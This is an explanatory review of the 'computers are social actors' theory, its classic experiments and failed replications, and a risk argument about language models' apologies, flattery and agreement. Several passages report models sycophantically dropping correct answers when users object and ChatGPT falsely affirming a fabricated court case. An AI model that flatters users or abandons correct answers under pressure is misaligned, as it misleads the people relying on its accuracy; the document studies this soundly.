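# Computers as social actors and the risk from language models' tone, apologies, agreement and role-play

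## The claim that people treat computers as social actors, and the risk argument built on it

"Computers are social actors" (CASA) is a claim from communication research that people apply to computers the social rules they learned with other people, such as politeness and returning favours, even though they know they are dealing with machines. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed it in the early 1990s, using computers far simpler than today's. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce fluent replies full of thanks, sympathy, apology and agreement. If people treat chatbots the same way, they may believe the answers for reasons that have little to do with whether the answers are right.

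In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The user says this is wrong, and the chatbot replies, "You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry about that! I should have been more careful. The capital is Melbourne." The capital is actually Canberra. The second wrong answer comes with four social cues: a warm tone, an apology, agreement with the user, and a persona, the "I" who should have been more careful. None of these cues indicates whether Melbourne is the capital.

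The best current models seldom get a capital city wrong, but related errors do occur. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) opens with the reverse case, in which a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, the user says this is false, and the model apologises, agrees and changes its answer to Edinburgh. A documented case comes from a 2023 New York lawsuit. The lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, a nonexistent court decision it had supplied, was a real case, and ChatGPT said yes. When he asked for the source, its answer began "I apologize for the confusion earlier" and then said the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases, according to the transcript reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

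It is less clear how readily today's products give way when users push back. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged correct climate answers from 15 models, and all 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers. Illingworth then ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change, and only one of the three products gave way.

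### What CASA claims, and what it leaves open

*Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford (Nass, 1992), already contained the name and the main idea. A paper with the same main title followed in 1994, and Byron Reeves and Nass collected the work in a book in 1996. The researchers took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held. For example, people judge a performance more kindly when the performer is the one asking, and the Stanford group reported that people do the same when a computer asks about its own performance.

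Drawing on thirty-five studies, Reeves and Nass made the broad claim in *The Media Equation* that "Media equal real life". They applied it to children, students, business people and technology experts, and to equipment as simple as text on an ordinary screen. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) claimed more carefully that experimenters can induce people to behave *as if* computers warranted human treatment, even though these people *know* that the machines do not.

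So CASA is not the claim that users mistake the machine for a person. The Stanford group changed its wording on this point. In the abstract of the 1992 talk, it wrote that computer-sophisticated people "exhibit anthropomorphism", but in the 1996 book it called anthropomorphism rare and denied that it is the basis of the effect. The change matters for any remedy, because a label reading "this is a machine" ought to stop social behaviour towards computers if a mistaken belief causes it, but gives no new information to people who behave socially while knowing that they are using a machine.

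Reeves and Nass allow that users can override their social responses with deliberate thought, but add that people find this hard to keep up and tend not to do it when tired or busy. CASA is a claim about users and implies nothing about whether the machine has an inner life. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses "social actor" more broadly, to mean any entity whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others, and also says that calling language models social actors does not imply consciousness or moral agency.

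Recent papers differ in emphasis on whether the 1990s result still holds. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the core assumption as still valid, with possible limits for desktop computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically used a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt to the user and carry information from one conversation to the next. These differences could strengthen the social response or give people enough practice to develop separate habits for machines.

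### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social cue | A feature of a machine's output or presentation that in people would call for a social response | A reply that begins "I'm sorry" |
| Social response | Behaviour or judgement towards a machine that follows a rule for dealing with people | Typing "no problem" after that apology |
| Anthropomorphism | Attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or a character to something that is not human | Thinking that the chatbot feels bad about its mistake |
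| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support | Praise for a hopeless business plan, addressed to the person who wrote it |
| Persona | The character a model presents: its name, manner, stated preferences and way of speaking of itself | An assistant with a first name and a professed love of puzzles |
| Trust | A user's attitude that a system can be depended on; researchers usually measure it by questionnaire | Ticking "agree" beside "this assistant is dependable" |
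| Reliance | What a user does: accepting or acting on the output, whatever the stated attitude | Taking the suggested dose without reading the leaflet |

The person who types "no problem" may do so from habit and, if asked, deny that the program feels anything. CASA is mainly about this kind of social response, which occurs without anthropomorphism. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish anthropomorphism, which is the user's interpretation, from anthropomorphic design, in which a developer deliberately gives a system a name, a voice or emotional language. They also mention the older term "ELIZA effect", named after a 1960s chatbot whose users read far more understanding into it than its simple mechanism justified.

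Trust and reliance can also differ. Someone may say in a survey that chatbots are untrustworthy, then paste a chatbot's answer into an email. A study that measures only one of the two therefore doesn't establish the other. The risk argument is mostly about reliance, in particular poor calibration, which is a mismatch between how far a user relies on a system and how often that system is right.

### Why language models give social cues

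Language models apologize and congratulate largely because they learn to continue text, most of it written by people. In that text, people tend to answer a complaint about a wrong date with an apology, and good news with congratulations. A model learns these patterns along with grammar and spelling. Learning them does not require the model to feel regret or pleasure.

Developers then tune the model on people's ratings of its replies, so that it produces more of what raters like. Raters like courtesy and, to some extent, being told that they are right. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work that traces sycophancy partly to this bias toward agreement in the rating data.

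The chat format adds social cues, because text arrives in turns, as in a conversation between two people, and the model writes its side in the first person. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted the human-like features of ChatGPT's output into 17 kinds, with examples such as "I apologize for the confusion" and "Glad you enjoyed it!". When asked directly about feelings, ChatGPT often gave a disclaimer, also in the first person: "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do". The researchers chose half of their 2,000 logged replies for words such as "I" and "you" and wrote further prompts to draw out human-like talk, so their list shows the range of such cues but not how common each one is.

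Developers could choose not to have chatbots say "I". In 2023, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the ChatGPT reply "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." His alternative was to state that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests (quoted in FlowingData, 2025, from an article by Kashmir Hill in the New York Times). With this wording, the user learns as much about the refusal and also who is responsible for it. Companies have a reason to keep the friendlier version, though. In Hindi (2025), in *Robert*, the information scientist Lionel Robert calls users' dependence on chatbots "problematic" and then "good for business".

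### The risk argument

The worry about chatbots' social manner often appears as a general unease. Set out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. People respond socially to cues from a machine that they know to be a machine.
2. Language models give such cues constantly.
3. Between people, these cues carry information about goodwill, remorse, independent judgement or a stable character. From a model they carry that information less well, or not at all.
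4. The social response raises users' trust or reliance without an equal rise in the model's reliability.
5. Users therefore catch the model's errors less often, and the errors cost more.

Some of the premises can be true even if others are false. If premise 1 were false, premises 4 and 5 could still be true, with a different cause. A friendly reply might raise reliance because readers take good manners as a sign of a well-made product. But if premise 3 were false, a social response would be a sensible way to use a chatbot, since the cues would give the user accurate information. The argument also doesn't depend on models performing badly. A model that is right 98 times in 100 can do more harm than a less accurate one if its users have stopped checking for errors.

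**Premise 1** is a claim about people that experiments can refute. It would fail if people treated a machine that gives a cue the same way as one that doesn't, or if the difference disappeared once they had some experience of the machine. It would also fail if participants were thinking of the programmer, because politeness towards a programmer is ordinary politeness towards a person.

**Premise 2** can be tested by counting how often the behaviours occur. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had one model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four systems from 2024. Validation of the user and first-person pronouns each appeared in more than half of the messages from all four systems. Most of the other behaviours tended to appear only after the first turn, so a single-question test would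 have missed many instances of them. Alnasser and colleagues collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to user challenges and found validation in 85 per cent and an explicit apology in 33 per cent.

Both counts come from simulated conversations that invited social language. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote opening questions meant to draw it out, and Alnasser and colleagues looked only at what follows an objection. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula may see very little social language. If logs from a fair sample of ordinary use showed few cues outside personal conversations, premise 2 would have to be weakened to "often, in some settings".

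**Premise 3** depends on what a cue predicts. When a colleague apologises for an error, the listener expects the error to be gone from the next version. In the data of Alnasser and colleagues, 59 per cent of replies with an apology kept the original claim, compared with about 68 per cent of replies without one, calculated from their totals. Replies with an apology were therefore only slightly more likely to have changed the answer. Keeping the claim was often right, since the simulated users also objected to sound answers. But the reader sees the same "I apologize" whether or not the claim has changed.

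Games between models also support premise 3. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports that cooperative language and compensation preceded mutual cooperation in some exchanges and continued mutual defection in others, with large differences between models. Premise 3 would be false if models' social cues worked as they do between people, for example if apologies reliably preceded better answers or if models withheld agreement when the user was wrong. It could also be false for only some cues, or for only one company's model.

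To test **premise 4**, an experimenter has to vary the cue, hold the content fixed, and record how often people accept right answers and wrong ones. The premise would be refuted if the cue made no difference to acceptance, or if it raised acceptance only of right answers, which would mean that it had improved calibration. The teammate experiment of Nass and colleagues came close to this design thirty years ago. Fifty-six students ranked twelve items for survival in the desert, saw a computer's ranking, and ranked the items again. The computer produced its list by shuffling each student's first ranking according to a fixed scheme. Students who expected to be evaluated together with the computer still moved further towards its list than the others did, and rated its information more highly. Their reliance rose although the quality of the advice did not change. But a shared stake in the result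 caused the rise, and it does not follow that a kind tone or an apology would do the same.

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides field data on apologies. In 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates, apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use more strongly than any kind of completed task did. Ammari, Chen and colleagues use CASA to explain this, arguing that users find it rewarding when a breakdown is acknowledged and put right. But the study measured continued use rather than belief in a particular answer, and students who bother to argue with a chatbot may be keener users to begin with.

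**Premise 5** needs evidence about checking. It would be false if people who respond socially to a model verify its output as often as everyone else, or if somebody further along reliably catches the mistake before it does much harm. Schwartz's case shows how hard the causes are to separate. He looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it, but the brief cited it anyway. According to The Irish Times' *I apologize for the confusion earlier* (2023), he said that ChatGPT had provided reassurances, which fits the risk argument. But the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), also records his testimony that he thought the website "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". That is a mistake about what kind of tool ChatGPT is, and a person could make it with a program that never apologised. Opposing lawyers reported within two weeks that they could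 not locate the cases. Much of the harm came afterwards, from lawyers who kept defending the citations until late May.

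## The classic experiments and their replications

*The User-In-Context Framework* notes that users showed the effects even while denying that computers warrant social treatment, so asking people whether they respond socially to machines does not settle premise 1. The Stanford group therefore looked for social behaviour indirectly. In two of its best-known experiments, all participants began with a session at a computer, then some continued at that computer while others moved to an identical one. The move should make no difference if a computer is only a tool, but people who apply social rules to computers will treat the one they have worked with differently from the other.

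### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass illustrate the politeness rule with their own book. A reader would probably tell either of them that it was fine, but might be less flattering when talking to a stranger. The experiment put a computer in the author's place. The group reported it in their 1994 paper, and *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) gives a fuller account. Heyselaar (2023) followed the original scripts and describes the procedure in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

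Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer, for example that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, the student marked how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had said that the computer would use these answers to choose facts from a store of 1,000, but everyone saw the same 20 facts in the same order. The cover story was meant to make the session feel like an exchange.

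The students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. The computer went through the answers one at a time and gave every student a score of 8 out of 12, whatever they had answered. As it did so, it praised its own teaching with lines such as "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well," which left little doubt that a polite evaluation would be a positive one.

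Finally, the student rated the computer on a list of adjectives, including "helpful", "competent" and "warm". One group entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them, another used an identical computer in the next room, and a third used pencil and paper.

Each group had ten students. On an index out of ten, those who answered on the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, and those who answered next door gave it 4.5. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers had predicted because they expected white lies to be more alike than honest opinions. The pencil-and-paper group was less positive too, but the change of medium, rather than politeness, could explain that difference. A second study with 30 people and a talking computer produced the same pattern.

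The comparison between the two computers is also evidence against the idea that students were being polite to the programmer. The same programmer wrote the software for both machines, so politeness toward that person should have raised both sets of ratings equally.

The researchers kept the computer's manner as plain as they could. The text version showed no faces and made no sounds. The computer called itself "this computer" and never "I", addressed the student as "you" without a name, and used no language that suggested a self or emotions. If it had introduced itself as Sam and said it hoped the student had enjoyed the lesson, people might have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to play along. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Without them, any politeness would have to be a response to text on a screen, some interaction, and the computer's role as a tutor. The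 original result was impressive because there were so few social cues, but for the same reason, a later failure to repeat it applies, strictly speaking, only to machines with almost none.

### The reciprocity and teammate experiments

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, used the two-computer design to test the rule that people should help those who have helped them. First, a computer appeared to search the web for information the 76 participants needed. Half of them got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In a supposedly unrelated task, they then compared colours on a screen to help "the computer" build a palette that matched human perception. They could do as many comparisons as they liked, and half of them did this task on a second, identical computer.

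After a useful search, people who stayed at the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons in 104 seconds, while those who moved made 5.9 in 60 seconds. The people who stayed also got more comparisons right (4.47 against 3.19), though this may be partly because they attempted nearly twice as many. After a mediocre search, the people who stayed did worse work than the people who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. This reversal counts against the explanation that changing computers interrupts people and makes them lose interest.

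The means are safer to use than the test statistics printed beside them. With about 19 people in each group, the statistic for the number of comparisons would imply a gap of almost five standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ from one another), which is very rare in social psychology. The report, a short conference paper, gives no measure of spread that readers could use to check the calculation.

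In the teammate experiment by Nass and colleagues, students ranked items for survival in the desert. Half learned that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with a teammate called the "blue computer". The other half learned that they were "blue individuals" who would work with a "green computer". Separately, half of the students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half expected to be evaluated on their own work alone.

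The shared evaluation shifted students' rankings towards the computer's by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic. Students who shared the evaluation also found the computer's information friendlier, although the text was the same for everyone. The team name made no detectable difference to any of the seven measures. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only when it makes people feel that they depend on each other.

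This result supports premise 1 less clearly than its status as a classic suggests. A shared name and colour, which is a purely social cue, had no effect. The manipulation that worked also gave students a practical reason to take the computer seriously, because they would share its evaluation. The higher ratings for friendliness are harder to explain this way. But several of the questionnaire measures overlap (two include the desire to reach agreement with the computer), so they are not six separate confirmations.

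### The direct replication of the politeness experiment

For almost thirty years nobody repeated the politeness experiment in its original form. According to Heyselaar, this was partly because the theory gave no reason to expect people's responses to change. Reeves and Nass claimed that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". They attributed this to a brain that evolved when only living things behaved socially, and thirty years is too short for the brain to evolve much.

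Heyselaar ran the experiment in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands with 132 participants, whose average age was about 23. Heyselaar reused the original scripts, facts and self-praise but left out the pencil-and-paper group. Seventy-four participants rated the computer on the machine they had used, and 58 rated it on an identical one in a neighbouring room.

| | Same computer | Different computer |
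|---|---|---|
| Average rating, original | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of the answers, original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of the answers, replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The effect was close to zero in the replication, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of −0.03. The original d, calculated from the test statistic, was about 1.6, but that estimate is very uncertain because each group had only ten people (95 per cent interval about 0.5 to 2.6). The replication's interval, about −0.37 to 0.31, excludes an effect of the original size and even a medium-sized one, but not a small one, which would take close to 400 people in each group to detect reliably.

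Heyselaar raises the possible objection that people now tend to assume all computers share data through the cloud. Participants may therefore have thought the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The averages are compatible with this, since both groups in 2022 gave ratings about as high as the polite group's in the 1990s. But comparing raw scores from Californian and Dutch students decades apart gives only weak evidence, and the Dutch students may have liked the tutor more. Repeating the experiment with one computer visibly offline would help to decide between these explanations.

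A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect but older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The preprint attributes the difference to younger people's familiarity with social cues from computers. The ages fit that explanation fairly well, because a 20-year-old student in 1993 turned 51 in 2024. But age groups differ in other ways too, and older participants may just be more polite. If unfamiliarity were the whole cause, people in their sixties and seventies should also show the effect at least as strongly as those aged 43 to 51. Dividing a sample into age groups can produce a pattern like this by chance, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

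### Robots, smartphones and chatbots

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 paper, a failed one by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020. In that experiment, 107 students at a military university in Munich each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot with many more social cues than the desktop computer of 1994. Pepper gestured, nodded and talked about wanting to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink, while an operator in another room secretly controlled it. The students then rated the robot and the conversation aloud. Depending on the group, the questions came from Pepper, a different robot or a tablet computer.

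On a five-point scale of likability, Pepper scored 3.05 when it asked about itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the ratings of the conversation showed no politeness either. Pepper did score higher when it asked about itself than when the other robot asked, as CASA predicts, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. But if richer cues were enough to produce politeness, Pepper should also have scored higher when it asked about itself than when the tablet asked.

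Heyselaar counts some studies with other devices as successes, but at least one of them is ambiguous. In an experiment with smartphones, 108 people learned facts from a phone and then rated it on that phone, on another phone of the same model, or on their own. Ratings hardly differed between the first two groups, which is the comparison that matches the Stanford design. Only people who used their own phone gave significantly harsher ratings. The researchers interpret this as loyalty to one's own device, which would be a different kind of social response, but people may also answer more freely on a device that doesn't belong to the experimenter.

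For chatbots, the closest recent evidence is *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a Tilburg University study that repeats a 2019 experiment on customer-service chatbots. It tests whether a chatbot that writes in a "conversational human voice" gives people a stronger sense that somebody is there, which researchers call social presence, and whether this improves their opinion of the brand. Both effects appeared again but were generally smaller than in 2019. The human voice had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. The study supports the claim that people still react to human-like wording, but it did not test whether they follow a social rule such as politeness towards the chatbot.

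### Comparisons with a human partner

None of the three Stanford experiments tested a person in the computer's place. The experiments could therefore show that people follow a social rule with a computer, but not that they follow it as strongly as they do with a person.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave forty students a mock job interview over loudspeakers. Half expected a live human interviewer speaking over a poor internet connection, and half expected an artificially intelligent program. All of them heard the same recording of a distorted voice asking ten questions, and each then learned whether they had got the job. A hidden camera filmed their faces.

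On average, students smiled during 13 per cent of the "human" interviewer's questions, compared with 8 per cent of the "computer" interviewer's. They went on talking to fill a silence during 47 per cent of the questions with the "human" and 28 per cent with the "computer". Yet they rated the two interviewers about equally for likability and expertise. Getting the job improved their opinion of the interviewer, whether it was labelled a human or a computer.

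Under CASA, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern, with people denying that the machine is a social partner but treating it as one in practice. Here the difference appeared in behaviour and not in the questionnaire. But the study had little power to detect differences in the ratings, so "about equally" is a rough finding. The judges coded seven kinds of behaviour, but only smiles and silence-filling gave usable data. Many students also doubted that the "human" was human, which probably narrowed the measured gap. In a similar study with text messages, *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz found more interpersonal behaviour when participants believed that their partner was a person.

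A gap of this kind is compatible with premise 1, which requires only that people respond socially to computers. People did smile at the "computer", though less often. The gap does contradict the stronger slogan that media equal real life.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared a human partner with an artificial one of matching performance. People were less generous to the artificial partner, for example giving it a smaller share when they could divide a sum as they pleased, and felt less guilt about treating it badly. They also saw it as less likeable and less competent. But they generally trusted it about as much as a human partner, and adapted their behaviour to it to a similar degree. The evidence for equal trust was strong in studies that measured behaviour, such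 as relying on the partner under uncertainty, but ambiguous in those that used questionnaires.

People show machines less kindness and fairness than they show other people, but rely on them about as much. This combination is worrying because reliance can harm the user, while kindness and fairness would benefit the machine. However, equal reliance may not be a social response. The artificial partners in these studies performed as well as the human ones, so it was reasonable to rely on them equally. People also rely on a satnav without feeling any fellowship with it. Zhou and colleagues show that people are willing to depend on machines, but not whether a machine's politeness affects that willingness.

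### Three explanations for the missing effect

Perhaps the original effect was never as large as it seemed. With ten people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations before the usual test counts it as significant, so any significant result from such a study will look large, whatever the true effect. If the true effect was 0.5 standard deviations, which is respectable for social psychology, an experiment of that size would detect it less than one time in five, and two such experiments would both detect it about one time in thirty. So either politeness towards computers was very strong in the 1990s, or the published successes are the lucky ones among a larger number of attempts. The small samples explain the later failures without any change in people or machines. They explain less well why a rather larger experiment on reciprocity, and another on teamwork, also gave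 clear results. However, nobody seems to have repeated either experiment as directly as Heyselaar repeated the politeness study.

Heyselaar prefers the explanation that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, at a time when hardly anybody had the internet at home. A computer that taught, tested and commented was new to them. Heyselaar also cites studies in which people tired of a new machine. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. People who chatted with the same chatbot for three weeks found it less likeable and less believable each time.

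These studies measured enthusiasm, however, which is different from following a social rule. People can grow bored with a colleague and still say thank you. The wider pattern Heyselaar describes, in which new devices produce effects and familiar ones don't, also depends on which devices are counted as new at the time. One of the supposedly familiar devices is a "text-based chatbot" from 2003, but judging by the title in Heyselaar's reference list, that study was about web and telephone surveys. The robot experiment in Munich is a counterexample to the pattern. Only 5 of its 107 participants had taken part in a robot experiment before, so Pepper should have been novel to nearly all of them, yet they were no more polite to it than to a tablet.

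Another possibility is that the cues of the 1994 computer have become too weak. Plain text that responded to the user was once the most sociable thing a machine could produce. Now that ticket machines display the same kind of text, people may need a voice, a name or a real conversation before they respond socially. *The Artificial Personality Model* accepts a similar limit for desktop PCs, based on Heyselaar's result. This explanation departs from the original theory, which held that minimal cues were enough. If defenders of the theory can require more cues after each failed replication, the claim will soon be untestable. They would need to state in advance which cues should suffice, and the Munich robot's voice, gestures and small talk would have seemed likely to be enough.

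None of the three explanations accounts for all the results, but all three can be true together. The most plausible reading of the evidence seems to be that the effect was moderate in the 1990s, that studies at the time exaggerated it, and that it may have weakened further as people got used to computers. This reading supports only a weaker form of premise 1, in which some people follow some social rules with some machines, and the strength of the response has to be measured separately for each kind of machine.

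### Will responses to chatbots fade as well?

The explanations make different predictions about language models, and Heyselaar's is the boldest. If social responses depend on novelty, people will stop treating chatbots and robots as social actors too, perhaps within a generation. The risk would then be temporary, and new users would be the most exposed to it.

The obvious reply is that the null result is weak evidence about chatbots, because they differ so much from the Stanford tutor. The experimenters had removed any "I", name or expression of feeling from the tutor. Chatbots have all three, and they respond to what a user has written, whereas the tutor only appeared to adapt. If weak cues explain the null result, users should keep responding socially to chatbots for as long as the cues stay strong, even as they gain experience.

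Records of real conversations offer some support for both sides. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that users often wrote "please" and "thank you" to language models but seldom apologised to them. "Please" was rare in the opening message, rose steeply afterwards and then fell again, whereas people talking to each other usually say it with the first request. The paper suggests that users begin as if they were typing into a search engine and adopt human manners once the model answers like a person, especially because language models are so new. That would be an example of premise 1, strengthened by novelty. But people may also say "please" because they think it gets better answers, and the pattern may partly reflect differences between users who write several messages and those who write only one.

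*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment that tracked the politeness of 1,684 participants over a session. Their politeness declined faster with an AI system than with another person, and a human-like avatar slowed the decline. The decline fits Heyselaar's account and the effect of the avatar fits the reply, which suggests that familiarity and cues both matter. But the experiment covered a single session with one unnamed model from mid-2024, and a decline over an hour may have little to do with a decline over years. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to follow the same people through months of ordinary use and see whether the response levels off or disappears.

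No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the same-machine design with a language model. The most similar studies address other questions. For example, *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* examines whether users think better of a chatbot's answer after thanking it, so it treats politeness as the cause rather than the outcome.

The missing experiment would be cheap to run. A chatbot could tutor people for twenty minutes, and then one group would rate it in the same conversation and another on a plain web form. It is harder to choose an equivalent of the identical computer next door, which could be a new conversation with the same model, the same model under another name, or a rival company's chatbot. These options test, respectively, whether users are being polite to the conversation, the character or the brand. Each group would also need several hundred people, since the replications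 suggest that any effect may be small. If the ratings were equal in every condition, the best-known example for premise 1 would not hold for language models, which the risk argument is about. If they were higher in the original conversation, companies that ask "Was this helpful?" inside the chat would be collecting politeness along with honest opinion, and training their next models on both.

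## Why people respond socially to a machine

Whether people will keep treating chatbots socially depends on why they do so. Researchers have offered at least half a dozen explanations, and they disagree about whether it helps a user to remember that the chatbot is a machine.

### Mindlessness

Nass and Moon gave the explanation most closely tied to CASA in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). They took the term "mindlessness" from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it for a state in which a person follows a learned script without noticing what is new about the situation. A script is a remembered sequence of behaviour for a recurring situation. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, give the example of ordering a beer, which a person can do in an unfamiliar bar without working out the steps again. Similarly, "I'm sorry" from a chatbot may trigger the script for receiving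 an apology, so that the user types "no problem" before considering whether a chatbot is something that can be forgiven.

Nass and Moon call this mindless because people apply the script while "essentially ignoring the cues that reveal the essential asocial nature of the computer". They report that participants applied gender stereotypes to computers, rating one with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. In another experiment, people thought better of news segments on a television labelled for news than of the same segments on one labelled for news and entertainment. Hardly anyone would call a television a social partner, yet a label suggesting expertise was enough to change people's judgments, so this kind of mindlessness extends well beyond manners.

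If mindlessness is the cause, knowing that a computer is not a person gives users little protection, because they don't think about that fact when they respond. Reeves and Nass wrote of the media equation that "thinking will not make it go away". Since overriding a social response takes effort, anything that uses up attention should strengthen the response.

Nass and Moon held that a machine must show "enough cues" to trigger a script, but they did not say how many are enough, and they conceded that CASA "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". Some behaviour also looks too self-aware to be automatic. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, cite an experiment in which some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, presumably because they noticed the greeting was odd.

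### Attributing a mind to the machine

The main rival explanation is anthropomorphism, which means attributing a human-like mind to something that isn't human. In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argued that how readily people do this depends on three factors. The first is what they know about the thing, because people know most about human minds and use that knowledge when they have nothing better. The second is their need to predict and explain its behaviour, which is stronger when the thing is erratic. The third is their need for company. On this account, a lonely person who finds a chatbot unpredictable and has no idea how it works should anthropomorphise it most.

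This theory, unlike mindlessness, implies that people should differ in particular ways and that technical knowledge should weaken the response. The evidence has not supported the second prediction. According to Lombard and Xu, Nass and Moon saw no evidence that computer experts are immune, and a 2004 experiment found that people with more computer experience reacted more warmly to a computer's flattery. But years of using computers are a poor measure of understanding them, so this result is only weak evidence against the theory.

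Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation because they defined it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", and their participants denied holding this belief. Epley and colleagues, however, thought that anthropomorphism is partly automatic. Kim and Sundar tested this in *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) by asking people whether a website was human-like and, separately, how well words such as "friendly" and "personal" described it. Xu, Chen and Huang report in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (2022) that participants denied the website was human-like but used the personal words to describe it. Kim and Sundar concluded that people can anthropomorphise without meaning to. Their method is open to doubt, though, because a person may call a website "friendly" after careful thought and mean only that it is easy to use.

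Freire and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models under the name "linguistic pareidolia". Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds or the fronts of cars, and they suggest that coherent, responsive text similarly gives the impression of a mind behind the words. People can see a face in a cloud even though they know it is a cloud. If the analogy is right, a label would correct the user's belief without removing the impression. Freire and colleagues offer this as a structural analogy, not an experimental finding.

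If anthropomorphism can be automatic, the anthropomorphism and mindlessness explanations differ partly in terminology. They still disagree about whether people form an impression of somebody before they respond. In a pure script, "I'm sorry" leads straight to "no problem". In automatic anthropomorphism, "I'm sorry" first gives the impression that somebody regrets something, and the user responds to that impression. This matters when a chatbot makes a mistake, because a user who feels that somebody regrets it may also expect that somebody to take more care next time, while a user who only follows the script for apologies need not expect anything.

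### The machine or the people behind it

Both explanations, like premise 1, assume that the user responds to the machine and not to its programmers. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants the same session with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if people think of the programmers anyway. A second study, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person on a network, also found differences.

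The result rules out the idea that people who respond socially to a computer are really responding to its programmer. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which belongs to a company, runs in a distant data centre and often has a name. In 2011, Hong and Sundar reported that people using cloud computing shifted their attention from the machine in front of them to the service provider. They wrote that if people no longer responded socially to computers in the cloud, researchers would have to re-examine the idea of a mindless social response. Someone who reads a chatbot's "I apologize for the confusion" may therefore think the apology comes from a character, a program or a company.

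Whether a user trusts the company behind a chatbot or the character it presents affects whether that trust is reasonable. A company has a reputation to lose and can be sued, so a user who trusts a reply because of the company has some reason to, though perhaps not a very good one. A user who trusts it because the character sounds sorry has much less reason. Researchers cannot distinguish these users if their trust questionnaire refers only to "the chatbot".

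### Habits learned from machines, and the role of the situation

Gambino and colleagues accept that people respond mindlessly to machines but doubt that they always follow scripts for dealing with people. In the 1990s, people had no other scripts to follow. Since then they have spent years using voice assistants, automated phone lines and chat windows, and may have learned separate scripts for machines, which they now follow just as automatically. For example, a caller may say "agent" in a flat voice to a phone menu without planning to, though they would not normally speak that way to a receptionist.

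Machine scripts would explain why people's behaviour towards machines can be automatic and still differ from their behaviour towards people. The theory also fits Heyselaar's failure to replicate the politeness experiment. Gambino and colleagues point to studies that followed users over time: children's social responses to robots declined, while adults who did not trust a smartphone assistant at first came to trust it over two months. But the theory fits both results equally well. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out which machine scripts exist, and until that is known, almost any pattern of behaviour could count as one. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people may notice they are dealing with a machine and deliberately treat it as one.

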